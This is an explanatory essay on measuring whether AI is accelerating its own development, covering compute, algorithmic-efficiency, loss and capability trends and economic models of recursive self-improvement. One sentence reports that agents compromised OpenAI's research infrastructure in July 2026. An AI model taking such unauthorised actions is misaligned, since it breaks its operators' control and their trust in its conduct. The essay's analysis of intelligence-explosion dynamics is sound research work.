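# How trend data could show that AI is speeding up its own development

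## The trends, and what it would mean for AI to speed them up

AI companies now use AI systems to help build the next ones. The systems write code, run experiments and look for cheaper ways to train models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase by May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. If this help speeds up research, AI should be improving faster than before, and the change should appear in the figures that researchers already collect on chips, training methods and model performance. But those figures were rising steeply well before AI could write much useful code, and they could start rising faster for reasons unrelated to AI doing research.

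### What researchers track

Companies train AI models on specialised chips, so some of the data measure how many calculations a chip performs per second and how many calculations per second a dollar buys. Prices are hard to interpret because they depend on demand as well as technology. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd even counts rising compute prices as a possible sign of acceleration, reasoning that better algorithms make each hour on a scarce chip worth more.

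Total computing capacity is the combined computing power of all AI chips in use, measured in calculations per second or in multiples of some reference chip. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train one model.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance, so it doubles when the same result takes half the compute. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. Despite its name, algorithmic efficiency also includes gains from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's public training recipe with each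 year's public text collection. They credited data with a 12-fold gain from 2019 to 2025 and the recipes with a 3.7-fold gain.

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has never seen, after a first stage of training in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text. The loss is the logarithm of the model's perplexity, and lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely continuations. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wants developers to adopt this measure as a common yardstick. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before.

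A major limitation of loss, though, is that it does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Kaplan (2026) makes this point for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The losses of different companies' models also cannot safely be compared, because loss depends partly on how each model cuts text into fragments and on the text in the test.

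Those capability scores are points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research group Epoch AI. The index combines results from dozens of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number per model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. Like a point of IQ, an ECI point has no natural meaning, but it can be roughly related to training compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, so a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to about 15 points.

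Time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes on software tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. METR is now running out of tasks long enough to test new models, and could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in November that capabilities were getting harder to measure as they rose.

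### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

A quantity that triples every year (1, 3, 9, 27) has a constant growth rate, so its steepening curve on an ordinary graph doesn't mean that growth is speeding up. On a logarithmic scale, every tripling has the same height, so the same numbers form a straight line. The doubling time is also constant, at 12 × log 2 ÷ log 3, or 7.6 months.

Acceleration here means that the line on the logarithmic chart gets steeper and the doubling time gets shorter. If progress becomes twice as fast, the slope doubles, so a threefold yearly gain becomes ninefold rather than sixfold, with a doubling time of 3.8 months.

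The table converts some typical rates. The first three are estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, and the last two come from Anthropic.

| Trend | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing capacity | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Training compute of notable models | 4–5× | 5–6 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency, pretraining only | 3× | 7.6 months |
| Time horizon, earlier trend | 3.3× | 7 months |
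| Time horizon, recent trend | 8× | 4 months |

The figure in the third row is less certain than its decimal place suggests, because estimates that cover all of training range from 3.5× to 10× a year.

ECI and pretraining loss already behave like logarithms, so doubling times aren't useful for them. Analysts instead plot them on a linear scale and look for a change in slope. Linear growth in ECI corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

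### AI feedback and self-sustaining acceleration

AI could speed up AI research without doing so strongly enough to keep the process accelerating by itself. Much public argument doesn't distinguish between the two.

AI feedback here means any effect by which existing AI systems speed up the development of later ones. For example, a researcher might use a chatbot to find a bug in training code. Cunningham and colleagues observe that AI, like most technologies, has long had feedback loops of some kind. Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger condition. It requires growth to keep speeding up even if the number of researchers, the supply of compute and every other outside input stay fixed. In the simplest version of their model, this happens only if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the flow of further improvements by more than 1%.

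Suppose AI tools double the pace of algorithmic research and their help then stays at that level. The doubling time drops from 7.6 months to 3.8 and stays there, and the line on the logarithmic chart has a single kink. Under self-sustaining acceleration, the doubling time would keep shrinking, to three months, then two, then one, even if nobody added chips or staff. Shortly after the kink, the charts for the two cases may look much the same.

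People have used "recursive self-improvement" for both. In a note for METR, two of the economists' co-authors sort the ways people use the phrase. Everyone agrees that it refers to feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. Some, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any such feedback, while others reserve it for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic distinguishing a "prosaic" kind, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI labs, from a "maximalist" kind, in which the system builds its successor.

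The confusion goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. If the explosion always followed from this feedback, one term could cover both. Cunningham and colleagues show why it need not follow. New ideas may become harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, or a shortage of some input, such as compute for experiments, may slow the rest of the work. AI could then do all the research without progress accelerating. Progress could also accelerate while people still did part of the work.

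Recent evidence is stronger on whether AI development has sped up than on whether the acceleration would sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated in September 2026 that the feedback was strengthening but still too weak to sustain acceleration. METR then published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an inside look at the company. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took this as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is nearer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating with compute held fixed. His weighting seems right, because a doubled pace is direct evidence about the present speed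 but much weaker evidence about what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

### Four explanations of a steeper line

When a line on one of these charts bends upwards, AI feedback is one explanation among four.

Chance is the easiest explanation to underrate, because a couple of lucky scores at the end of a short series can produce a convincing bend. The series are short because leading models appear only a few times a year. OpenAI's loss data, for example, cover 13 models in about four years. The individual points are also uncertain. Epoch AI scores Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, at 154 on the ECI, with an uncertainty interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. At the exchange rate given above, that interval spans nearly a threefold difference in effective compute.

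Rising investment could also steepen the trend. The old straight line already includes steady growth in spending. Between 2023 and 2025, the leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year, and training compute grew even faster. Investment would steepen the line only if it grew faster than before, for example if research inputs went from tripling each year to quintupling. Better AI also brings in revenue, which pays for chips to train better AI. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop, and it counts as AI feedback under the broad definition. However, the loop does not involve AI doing research, and outside investors currently fund most of the labs' spending.

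A one-time change of method is harder to dismiss as an explanation for faster progress, because one happened in 2024. Companies began to release reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four capability measures had sped up, and that two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the trend best. AI systems of that period were too weak at research to have caused much of the speedup. A new method may raise capabilities once, or make them grow faster until developers have used up the easy gains.

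That leaves AI feedback, in which AI systems add to the research itself. Even a real effect may be brief. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" in which AI improves one part of the process until that part reaches its limit. For example, if the low-level programs that run on the chips already reach half of their maximum efficiency, AI can at most double their efficiency.

These explanations can all be partly true, and the same few data points can fit more than one of them. METR's inside assessment found that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's bend may instead be the gain from reasoning training that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's line steepened about twofold, once, in 2024, and Anthropic's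 did the same in late 2025. If this is right, the new slope should stay roughly constant, whereas feedback that is still strengthening would steepen it further. The size of the bend is also uncertain, since METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

### Where evidence of feedback could appear

Showing that AI is speeding up its own development requires measuring the speed of progress and establishing its cause. A threshold in Anthropic's safety policy covers both. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company must judge whether overall capabilities are advancing twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and whether the cause is plausibly AI's own work rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

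Doubling times measure how fast a trend is growing. An analyst fits one trend to the older data and another to the newer data, then tests whether the difference in doubling times is too large to be chance. With enough data, this test can rule out chance, but it cannot distinguish between the other three explanations because all of them shorten doubling times.

Residuals go some way towards the cause. The idea comes from economics, where the residual is the growth in output that remains after one has counted labour and capital. If effective compute rises twelvefold in a year and training compute fourfold, the remaining factor of three is a residual, and researchers usually label it algorithmic progress. They can then ask whether that progress has outrun the growth in research staff and in compute for experiments. An unexplained surplus would count against rising investment, provided that someone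 has measured the investment properly. It would still contain everything that nobody measured, a clever new training method included. (Statisticians also use "residual" for the distance of a single data point from a fitted line, and both senses are useful here.)

Differences and correlations between trends could also provide evidence. AI can rewrite training software today, but it does far less to speed up the construction of a chip factory. If algorithmic efficiency accelerates while chip production grows at its old rate, a general increase in funding becomes a weaker explanation, because it would tend to raise both. A new training method that people invented would produce the same gap, so the acceleration should also come after AI tools have become useful for improving algorithms. If several trends rise above their earlier paths in the same months, coincidence is less likely. However, ECI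 and time horizon both rely on tests weighted toward programming and mathematics, so a quirk in those tests could shift both trends at once.

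## The growth path that feedback predicts, and how investment can imitate it

To tell AI feedback from rising investment, we need to know how each would affect a trend. Cunningham and colleagues add AI to a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the resulting model, AI feedback and rising investment can produce exactly the same curve.

### How research feeds on its own results

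In the model, algorithmic efficiency, A, is a stock that research adds to. The flow of new improvements depends on research effort, R, which combines people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI assistants. If effort rises by 1%, the flow rises by λ%. λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

The flow also depends on A itself. If A rises by 1% and effort stays the same, the flow changes by (1 − β)%. Economists would expect this self-feedback in any field, with or without AI. Past discoveries give researchers better tools but also use up the easy ideas, and a larger β means the second effect matters more. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that developers can make only once. In industries from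 agriculture to semiconductors, the self-feedback is well below 1, and steady growth has required more and more researchers.

AI adds another loop, in which better algorithms raise the capability, C, of the models that a company can train with a given amount of compute, and more capable models add to research effort. Let φ be the percentage by which effort rises, through capability, when A rises by 1%. It equals the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithms multiplied by the elasticity of effort with respect to capability. The scale chosen for C does not affect φ, because a scale that raises one elasticity lowers the other by the same factor. In their note for METR, two of the economists describe the effect of capability on the pace of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship in the model.

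Adding self-feedback to the loop through capability gives the total elasticity of new progress to A:

total elasticity = (1 − β) + λ × φ

The total elasticity determines what would happen if companies stopped adding people and chips. Growth would gradually slow if it is below 1, stay exponential if it is exactly 1, and keep speeding up if it is above 1 (self-sustaining acceleration). If the elasticity stays constant, each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − total elasticity) times as long as the one before. The table shows the length of four successive doublings, in months, starting from 7.6.

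| Total elasticity | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6 | 15.1 | 30.3 | 60.6 |
| 0.5 | 7.6 | 10.7 | 15.1 | 21.4 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 1.5 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 2.7 |

If λ and β are both 1, the top row shows research without help from AI, and the row below it shows research with quite strong AI feedback (φ = 0.5). The feedback brings the fourth doubling forward from month 114 to month 55, but progress still slows down.

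In the bottom row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 26 months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) is not sure that anyone in the field literally expects this, and he shows that shrinking doubling times don't imply it. They are evidence of acceleration, but little evidence of where it ends. If a measure grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, its growth would speed up forever, but the measure would still be finite on every date. For it to become infinite by some date, the time needed to go once around the feedback loop would have to shrink towards zero, which Ord thinks highly unlikely.

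### The equation for the growth rate

In reality, companies keep adding people and chips, so the model also needs an equation that allows for their growth. With constant elasticities, the flow of improvements is proportional to R^λ × A^(1 − β). Dividing by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g_A, which is therefore proportional to R^λ × A^(−β). If g_R is the growth rate of effort, it follows that

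percentage change in g_A per year = λ × g_R − β × g_A

Growth rates here are natural logarithms, so tripling every year counts as 1.10 and sixfold growth as 1.79. Growing effort speeds up progress, while diminishing returns slow it down. Diminishing returns have a stronger effect when progress is already fast, because fast progress uses up ideas quickly. The two effects balance when g_A equals (λ ÷ β) × g_R. Cunningham and colleagues call λ ÷ β the return to research.

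They set the return at 1, a rough estimate based on algorithmic efficiency, staff and chips all having roughly tripled each year. The published figures that Tadepalli collected include 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. If effort triples every year, a return of 0.83 would give a doubling time of 9.1 months, and a return of 1.89 would give 4.0 months. An error in the return could therefore be as large as the effect that an analyst hopes to find.

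If the return is 1 and effort has tripled every year for a long time, algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, so it doubles every 7.6 months. If effort then starts to grow sixfold a year, algorithmic efficiency will in the long run grow sixfold a year too, with a doubling time of 12 × log 2 ÷ log 6, or about 4.6 months.

The doubling time takes a while to reach its new value. If λ and β are both 1, it is 5.1 months after one year and 4.7 after two. If both are 0.5, the return is still 1 but the change is slower, with a doubling time of 5.8 months after one year and 5.1 after two. During those years the doubling time would keep shrinking, much as it would under self-sustaining acceleration, even though it is only settling towards a new constant.

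The equation has no term for who or what supplied the effort. Suppose one company increases its effort sixfold each year by spending more on people and experiments, with no help from AI. At another, people and experiments triple each year, but AI assistance multiplies the resulting effort by two after one year, four after two and eight after three. Effort grows sixfold a year at both companies, so their curves for algorithmic efficiency are identical.

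The second company's AI feedback would also be well short of self-sustaining. For AI's contribution to double each year while algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold, φ needs to be only about 0.39. With λ and β at 1, the total elasticity is also 0.39. If the company stopped adding people and chips, its progress would slow. So proving that AI caused a steeper line would not prove that the acceleration could sustain itself.

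The model also implies that the speedup in the earlier example, where AI tools double the pace of research once and for all, would fade. Suppose AI doubles research effort overnight and then never helps more than that. With λ and β at 1, the doubling time drops from 7.6 months to 3.8, but it rises to 6.3 months after a year and 7.2 after two, because researchers reach the harder ideas sooner and slow down. To hold the doubling time at 3.8 months, effort would have to grow ninefold a year, so with people and chips still tripling, AI's contribution would have to triple every year too. A lasting change in slope therefore depends on rising uplift, which can't be established from a single survey showing that AI makes researchers twice as productive.

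### Feedback behind a straight line

A trend that stays straight doesn't rule out AI feedback either. Suppose growth in people and chips slows from threefold to 1.7-fold a year just as AI begins to add to research, with φ at 0.5. AI's contribution then also grows 1.7-fold a year. Since 1.7 × 1.7 is about 3, total effort still triples each year and the doubling time stays at 7.6 months, although AI now supplies half of the growth in effort.

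Companies' staff numbers were still growing quickly up to 2025, so there is little reason to think that this kind of masking explains the older trend. It could matter more in future if money, power or chips became scarce, because a trend that merely held steady could then be a sign of strong feedback.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar view with a different model. In his model, fast growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that improvements are amplifying one another. More money or compute speeds up everything without changing whether gains compound, and a process that has only just become self-amplifying may look like ordinary acceleration for some time.

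### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

So far the elasticities have been constant, but the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect would make them rise and fall.

Suppose that training a model takes 100 units of compute, split equally between two processes, and that AI can improve only one of them. The first time AI doubles the efficiency of that process, the total falls to 75 units, so overall efficiency rises by 33%. The second doubling reduces the total to 62.5, a gain of 20%, and the third reduces it to 56.25, a gain of 11%. Even if AI improves that process faster than ever, overall efficiency can never more than double, because the other process still uses 50 units. On a chart, the line for overall efficiency would steepen and then flatten until AI also learned to improve the other process.

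The spurts should come first where checking a result takes little time and compute. A company can quickly measure whether a change makes a model run faster. Finding out whether a new model architecture is better costs much more, because somebody has to train it. This is consistent with an experiment in which METR researchers let AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress roughly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, while spending on human work kept bringing returns for longer. The experiment covered only one small, heavily optimised task, so it is better evidence of how a spurt might end than of when one would end at an AI company.

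Other shortages could end an acceleration in the same way. Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research a given number of chips yields on those tasks. Both must improve quickly enough for acceleration to sustain itself. If only the yield improved, the tasks that still need people would limit overall progress, and if only the share grew, the company would have to spread the same chips over more work. His central estimates are 3.45 for the task share and 1.07 for the yield, against a threshold of 1 for each. The 95% interval for the yield runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the estimates don't settle whether acceleration would sustain itself.

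*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) adds a limit on how much work researchers can do at the same time. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements over several rounds. Some AI experiments also have to wait for the results of others. In the most restrictive of Trammell's three cases, the ability to divide research into parallel work improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth. Automating research could then raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

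Ord describes a similar path. At first, people do the research and growth is exponential. Growth speeds up as machines take over, settles into a faster exponential once the feedback loop can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. If he is right, successfully automating AI research would eventually produce a straight, steeper line on the chart, and so would a lasting increase in the growth rate of research budgets.

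A real acceleration could also be narrow, because the feedback loop needs only the capabilities that help improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues consider a version with two kinds of capability, in which the skills used in AI research feed back into algorithms and the broader skills that matter for the economy do not. Algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate while broad capabilities stayed on their old path, for instance because they depend on data that is hard to obtain. The economists think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, and that it would show up in work whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics.

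This affects which trend an analyst should watch. A measure based mostly on programming tasks may turn upward early and overstate how widespread the acceleration is. A measure of economic output may miss an acceleration already under way inside AI companies, so the two can diverge without either being wrong.

### The loop through revenue

The comparison between the two companies treated spending as independent of AI progress, but better AI also earns revenue that pays for more chips. Part of this feedback loop doesn't depend on better algorithms, since a company could keep its training methods unchanged and still improve its AI by buying more computing power.

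In their fullest model, Cunningham and colleagues add up three channels. The first is the familiar loop in which capable AI improves algorithms. In the second, revenue buys data and compute for training. In the third, revenue buys compute for experiments and for running AI researchers. Whether progress accelerates depends on their combined strength, so loops that are too weak to accelerate it alone could do so together. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study such combinations across the economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. They describe the simulation as simple, and its results depend heavily on the inputs, but it shows how much a calculation can miss if it leaves out the economic loop.

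Revenue growth gives some evidence of how strong this loop is. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, with Anthropic among the exceptions. If a company spent a constant share of its revenue on research and prices didn't change, its research inputs would also triple each year. That is enough to keep the old line straight. To bend it, revenue would have to start growing faster, or prices would have to fall faster.

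Investors, who still provide most of the money, base their decisions on what they expect AI to earn. This makes investment and AI feedback harder to separate, because an impressive new model can raise a company's budget before the model has earned anything. If AI helped build that model, AI is partly responsible for the larger budget. The money still counts as investment, so an analyst who subtracted the effect of investment from the trend would also subtract some of the AI feedback.

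Whether that is a mistake depends on the question. The revenue loop is a distraction if we want to know whether AI has become useful at research, but it may matter as much as the research itself if we want to forecast how fast AI will improve. It still can't contribute to self-sustaining acceleration in the sense used here, because that definition keeps the supply of compute fixed.

Research effort can also grow through either investment or AI feedback. AI assistants run on chips, and their contribution depends on how many a company runs and how good each one is. Paying for twice as many copies of the same assistant raises effort through investment, while replacing them with better assistants at the same cost raises it through AI feedback. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The company presumably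 moved so much compute because the assistants had become worth running, so the increase probably reflects both investment and AI feedback.

### Which shapes separate the explanations

The table lists four shapes that a trend in algorithmic efficiency could take on a logarithmic chart, and the possible causes of each.

| Shape | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Steadily growing investment, with or without weak AI feedback |
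| One lasting bend | Faster-growing investment, AI assistance that keeps growing, or a new method that keeps yielding gains |
| Steeper for a while, then back to the old slope | A one-time jump in investment, AI assistance that stops growing, a growth spurt, or a new method with limited gains |
| Steeper and steeper over many doublings | Strengthening AI feedback, self-sustaining or not, or investment that itself keeps accelerating |

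A single bend is the least informative of these, and it is what short series tend to show. The break that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's loss data is a real change of slope, but its shape fits AI feedback no better than it fits a catch-up in human research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, proposes that OpenAI was working through two years of delayed human research with compute it had not yet used for pretraining.

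A line that keeps getting steeper is better evidence, because investment alone can't produce one for long. With a return of 1, research inputs would have to grow ninefold a year for investment alone to hold the doubling time at 3.8 months, and 81-fold a year to hold it at 1.9 months. The world's total computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. One company can outpace that by taking a larger share, but it can't keep increasing its share for long. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every two months for a year or more, rising investment almost certainly couldn't be the main explanation.

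Even this would not prove that the acceleration was self-sustaining. If people and chips keep tripling each year and φ rises from zero to 0.5 and then to 0.75, the long-run doubling time falls from 7.6 months to 3.8 and then to 1.9. With λ and β at 1, the total elasticity stays below 1 throughout. Growth speeds up because the feedback gets stronger and multiplies the effect of a growing supply of people and chips.

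The choice of measure can also create the shape. Ord points out that progress in computer chess is roughly linear in Elo ratings but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. METR's time horizon has a related problem, because it is somewhat like the average time that a machine runs between failures. As a model nears perfect reliability on a set of tasks, its time horizon grows towards infinity, so the horizon's doubling time could shrink even if research had not sped up.

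Analysts can learn more by plotting progress alongside growth in people and chips. A slowdown in the supply of chips would be the most revealing event. If feedback were weak, progress would eventually slow too. If doubling times kept shrinking anyway, the slowdown would come close to the experiment that defines self-sustaining acceleration.

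## Delays before an effect becomes visible

In the equations above, a better algorithm adds to research effort as soon as somebody finds it. In reality, months pass before an improvement speeds up research, so AI could already be speeding up its own development inside a company while every published trend continues at its earlier rate.

### From one model to the next

Suppose a lab finishes a model that is good at programming. Researchers use it to write code and run experiments, and one experiment leads to a better training method. The lab uses that method in its next large training run, which produces a new base model (one that has only been pretrained). The lab then makes the base model useful through reinforcement learning and works with it internally for a while before releasing it. Outside groups can test the model and add a point to their charts only after the release.

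OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has some of the best public data on the first steps. At the start of 2026, the company's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code over many steps. By mid-August, the median researcher used them daily, consuming more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. The agents' total running time stayed below the researchers' total working time until June, but was about three times as long by mid-August. Agents therefore took more than half a year to go from a useful tool to a routine one, although part of this change must be due to better agents rather than slow adoption.

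Experiments per researcher were also higher in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's compute had grown a lot too, which would allow more experiments even without agents. And more experiments don't bring proportionally more progress, because the work that agents can't do starts to hold up the rest. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

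A finished idea then has to wait for the next training run. gw cites outside estimates that the largest runs take three to four months, and infers that five to six months separated two successive OpenAI base models, one nicknamed Spud and the one behind GPT-6.2 Astra. If ideas become ready at random times, the average wait is half that interval, or a little under three months. With training time added, the base model is finished about six months after the idea.

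The delay can be much longer. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A training run like that makes two years of gradual work appear as a sudden bend in the trend, so the date of the bend is a poor guide to when researchers had the ideas.

Three to four months may be typical only of the very largest training runs. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations each to train, and often far fewer. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would perform 10^26 calculations in about a month.

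The wait before a model's release adds another delay. The charts that Kaplan published for Anthropic end with three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. Anthropic had released none of them by early December. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Anyone plotting only public models was therefore missing almost four months of Anthropic's progress.

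These delays can change for reasons unrelated to research. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In a short data series, a pause like this could cause a dip and then a rebound that looks like acceleration.

### Which trends should move first

If AI is speeding up research, agent use, code written and experiments run should rise first. Training speed should follow, because engineers can time a faster program within hours and may be able to use it in a training run already under way. Algorithmic efficiency and loss at full scale should improve only when a new base model is trained, and capability scores should rise last.

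| Series | What has to happen first | Who usually sees it first |
|---|---|---|
| Agent use, code, experiments | Researchers adopt a useful model | The company |
| Training speed | A faster program passes its tests | The company |
| Algorithmic efficiency and loss | A new base model finishes pretraining | The company |
| Capability scores of internal models | Reinforcement learning on that base model | The company |
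| Public capability scores | Release and outside testing | Everyone |

Outsiders usually see only the last row. METR's staff saw more during their assessment of Anthropic, but the company removed much of what they saw from the published version. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the removed material included key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress. Those series should show an effect early.

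Some improvements skip part of this sequence. Reinforcement learning can start from an existing base model, so if AI helps to write better practice tasks, capability scores can rise without another pretraining run. In the forum post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) therefore expects AI's help with pretraining to take longer to show up than its help with later training, and guesses three to six months. Pretraining loss would not change if only the later training improved, as with GPT-4o and o3, so flat loss alongside rising scores is compatible with AI feedback.

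Kaplan writes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which gives a company early warning. But most of that lead time disappears in public data. For example, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plotted OpenAI's models by release date, so a model's loss and its capability score appear on the same day, even though the company knew the loss months earlier.

The trend in OpenAI's loss bent in early 2026, but the trends in capability indices did not. A delay can't explain a mismatch between the loss and the scores of the same released models, because those models have already been through reinforcement learning and testing. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, summarises METR's hypothesis that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use additional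 output, such as longer reasoning before an answer.

### Burtsev's model of delayed feedback

Burtsev's model, published in August 2026, shows why outsiders might not notice AI feedback becoming strong enough to amplify itself, even if they could see every data series immediately.

He measures research capability by the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks. Capability rises by one unit when the cost falls by a factor of about 2.7 (the base of natural logarithms). Higher capability has two opposite effects on further progress:

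- **Realized gain, g**, is the rate at which research productivity rises with capability because better AI helps with the research. It equals the gain that would be possible if the lab could use everything its AI produced, multiplied by the fraction that survives testing, review and integration into the next model.
- **Hardening of the research frontier, σ**, is the rate at which productivity falls with capability because the remaining problems are harder.

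Burtsev calls the ratio R = g ÷ σ a reproduction number. It works like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in later rounds of development, and if R is below 1, its effect fades.

This threshold is nearly the same as the one in the economists' model. If we measure capability by the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, hardening is β and realized gain is λ × φ. R is then λ × φ ÷ β, which is above 1 exactly when the total elasticity is above 1. Burtsev adds the delay, τ, between an improvement in capability and the resulting speedup in research.

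Consider a lab that gets a small lead over the path it would otherwise have followed. Let v be the speed at which its capability is growing. Harder problems wear the lead away, while feedback adds to it in proportion to how large it was τ years ago:

change in lead per year = −vσ × (lead now) + vg × (lead τ years ago)

When R is close to 1, the lead grows at a rate of approximately

vσ(R − 1) ÷ (1 + vσRτ)

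With R = 1.1, a delay of half a year and vσ = 0.5 per year, the lead would grow at 0.05 ÷ 1.275, or about 4% a year, and would take roughly 18 years to double. This rate applies only to the small lead, so the lab's total capability could still be growing very quickly. Nobody could see such slow growth in the lead on a chart where the uncertainty in a single model's score can cover a threefold difference in effective compute.

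The low value of R slows the lead's growth more than the delay does. R is barely above 1, so harder problems cancel almost all of the feedback. Even without any delay, the lead would grow by about 5% a year and need 14 years to double.

The next table shows how long a small lead takes to double for stronger feedback and faster research, again with a half-year delay. The column for vσ = 1.1 corresponds to algorithmic efficiency tripling each year with β at 1, as in the earlier examples. I solved the lead equation directly for these figures because the approximation gets worse as R moves away from 1.

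| R | vσ = 0.5 | vσ = 1.1 | Limit for very fast research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18 years | 10 years | 3.6 years |
| 1.5 | 3.8 years | 2.2 years | 10 months |
| 2 | 2.0 years | 1.2 years | 6 months |

The last column comes from Burtsev's limit on the growth rate, ln(R) ÷ τ. However fast research gets, each trip around the loop takes τ and multiplies the lead by at most R. With R = 1.1 and τ = 6 months, the lead can grow by at most 10% every six months. Extra staff and chips can bring a lab closer to this limit, but only a larger R or a shorter loop can raise it.

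Burtsev assumed the half-year delay rather than measuring it. He uses 0.3 years in a scenario with closed labs and a full year in one where rival blocs learn from each other slowly. Half a year looks somewhat short for improvements that depend on pretraining, because waiting for a run and then completing it may take that long before anyone uses the new model. It could be too long for improvements that come from reinforcement learning.

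### Why speed is poor evidence of self-amplification

The speed of research, v, multiplies both terms in the lead equation, so it does not affect R. A rich lab could progress very fast with R at 0.5, and a poorer lab could progress slowly with R at 1.1. Burtsev therefore considers fast progress neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification.

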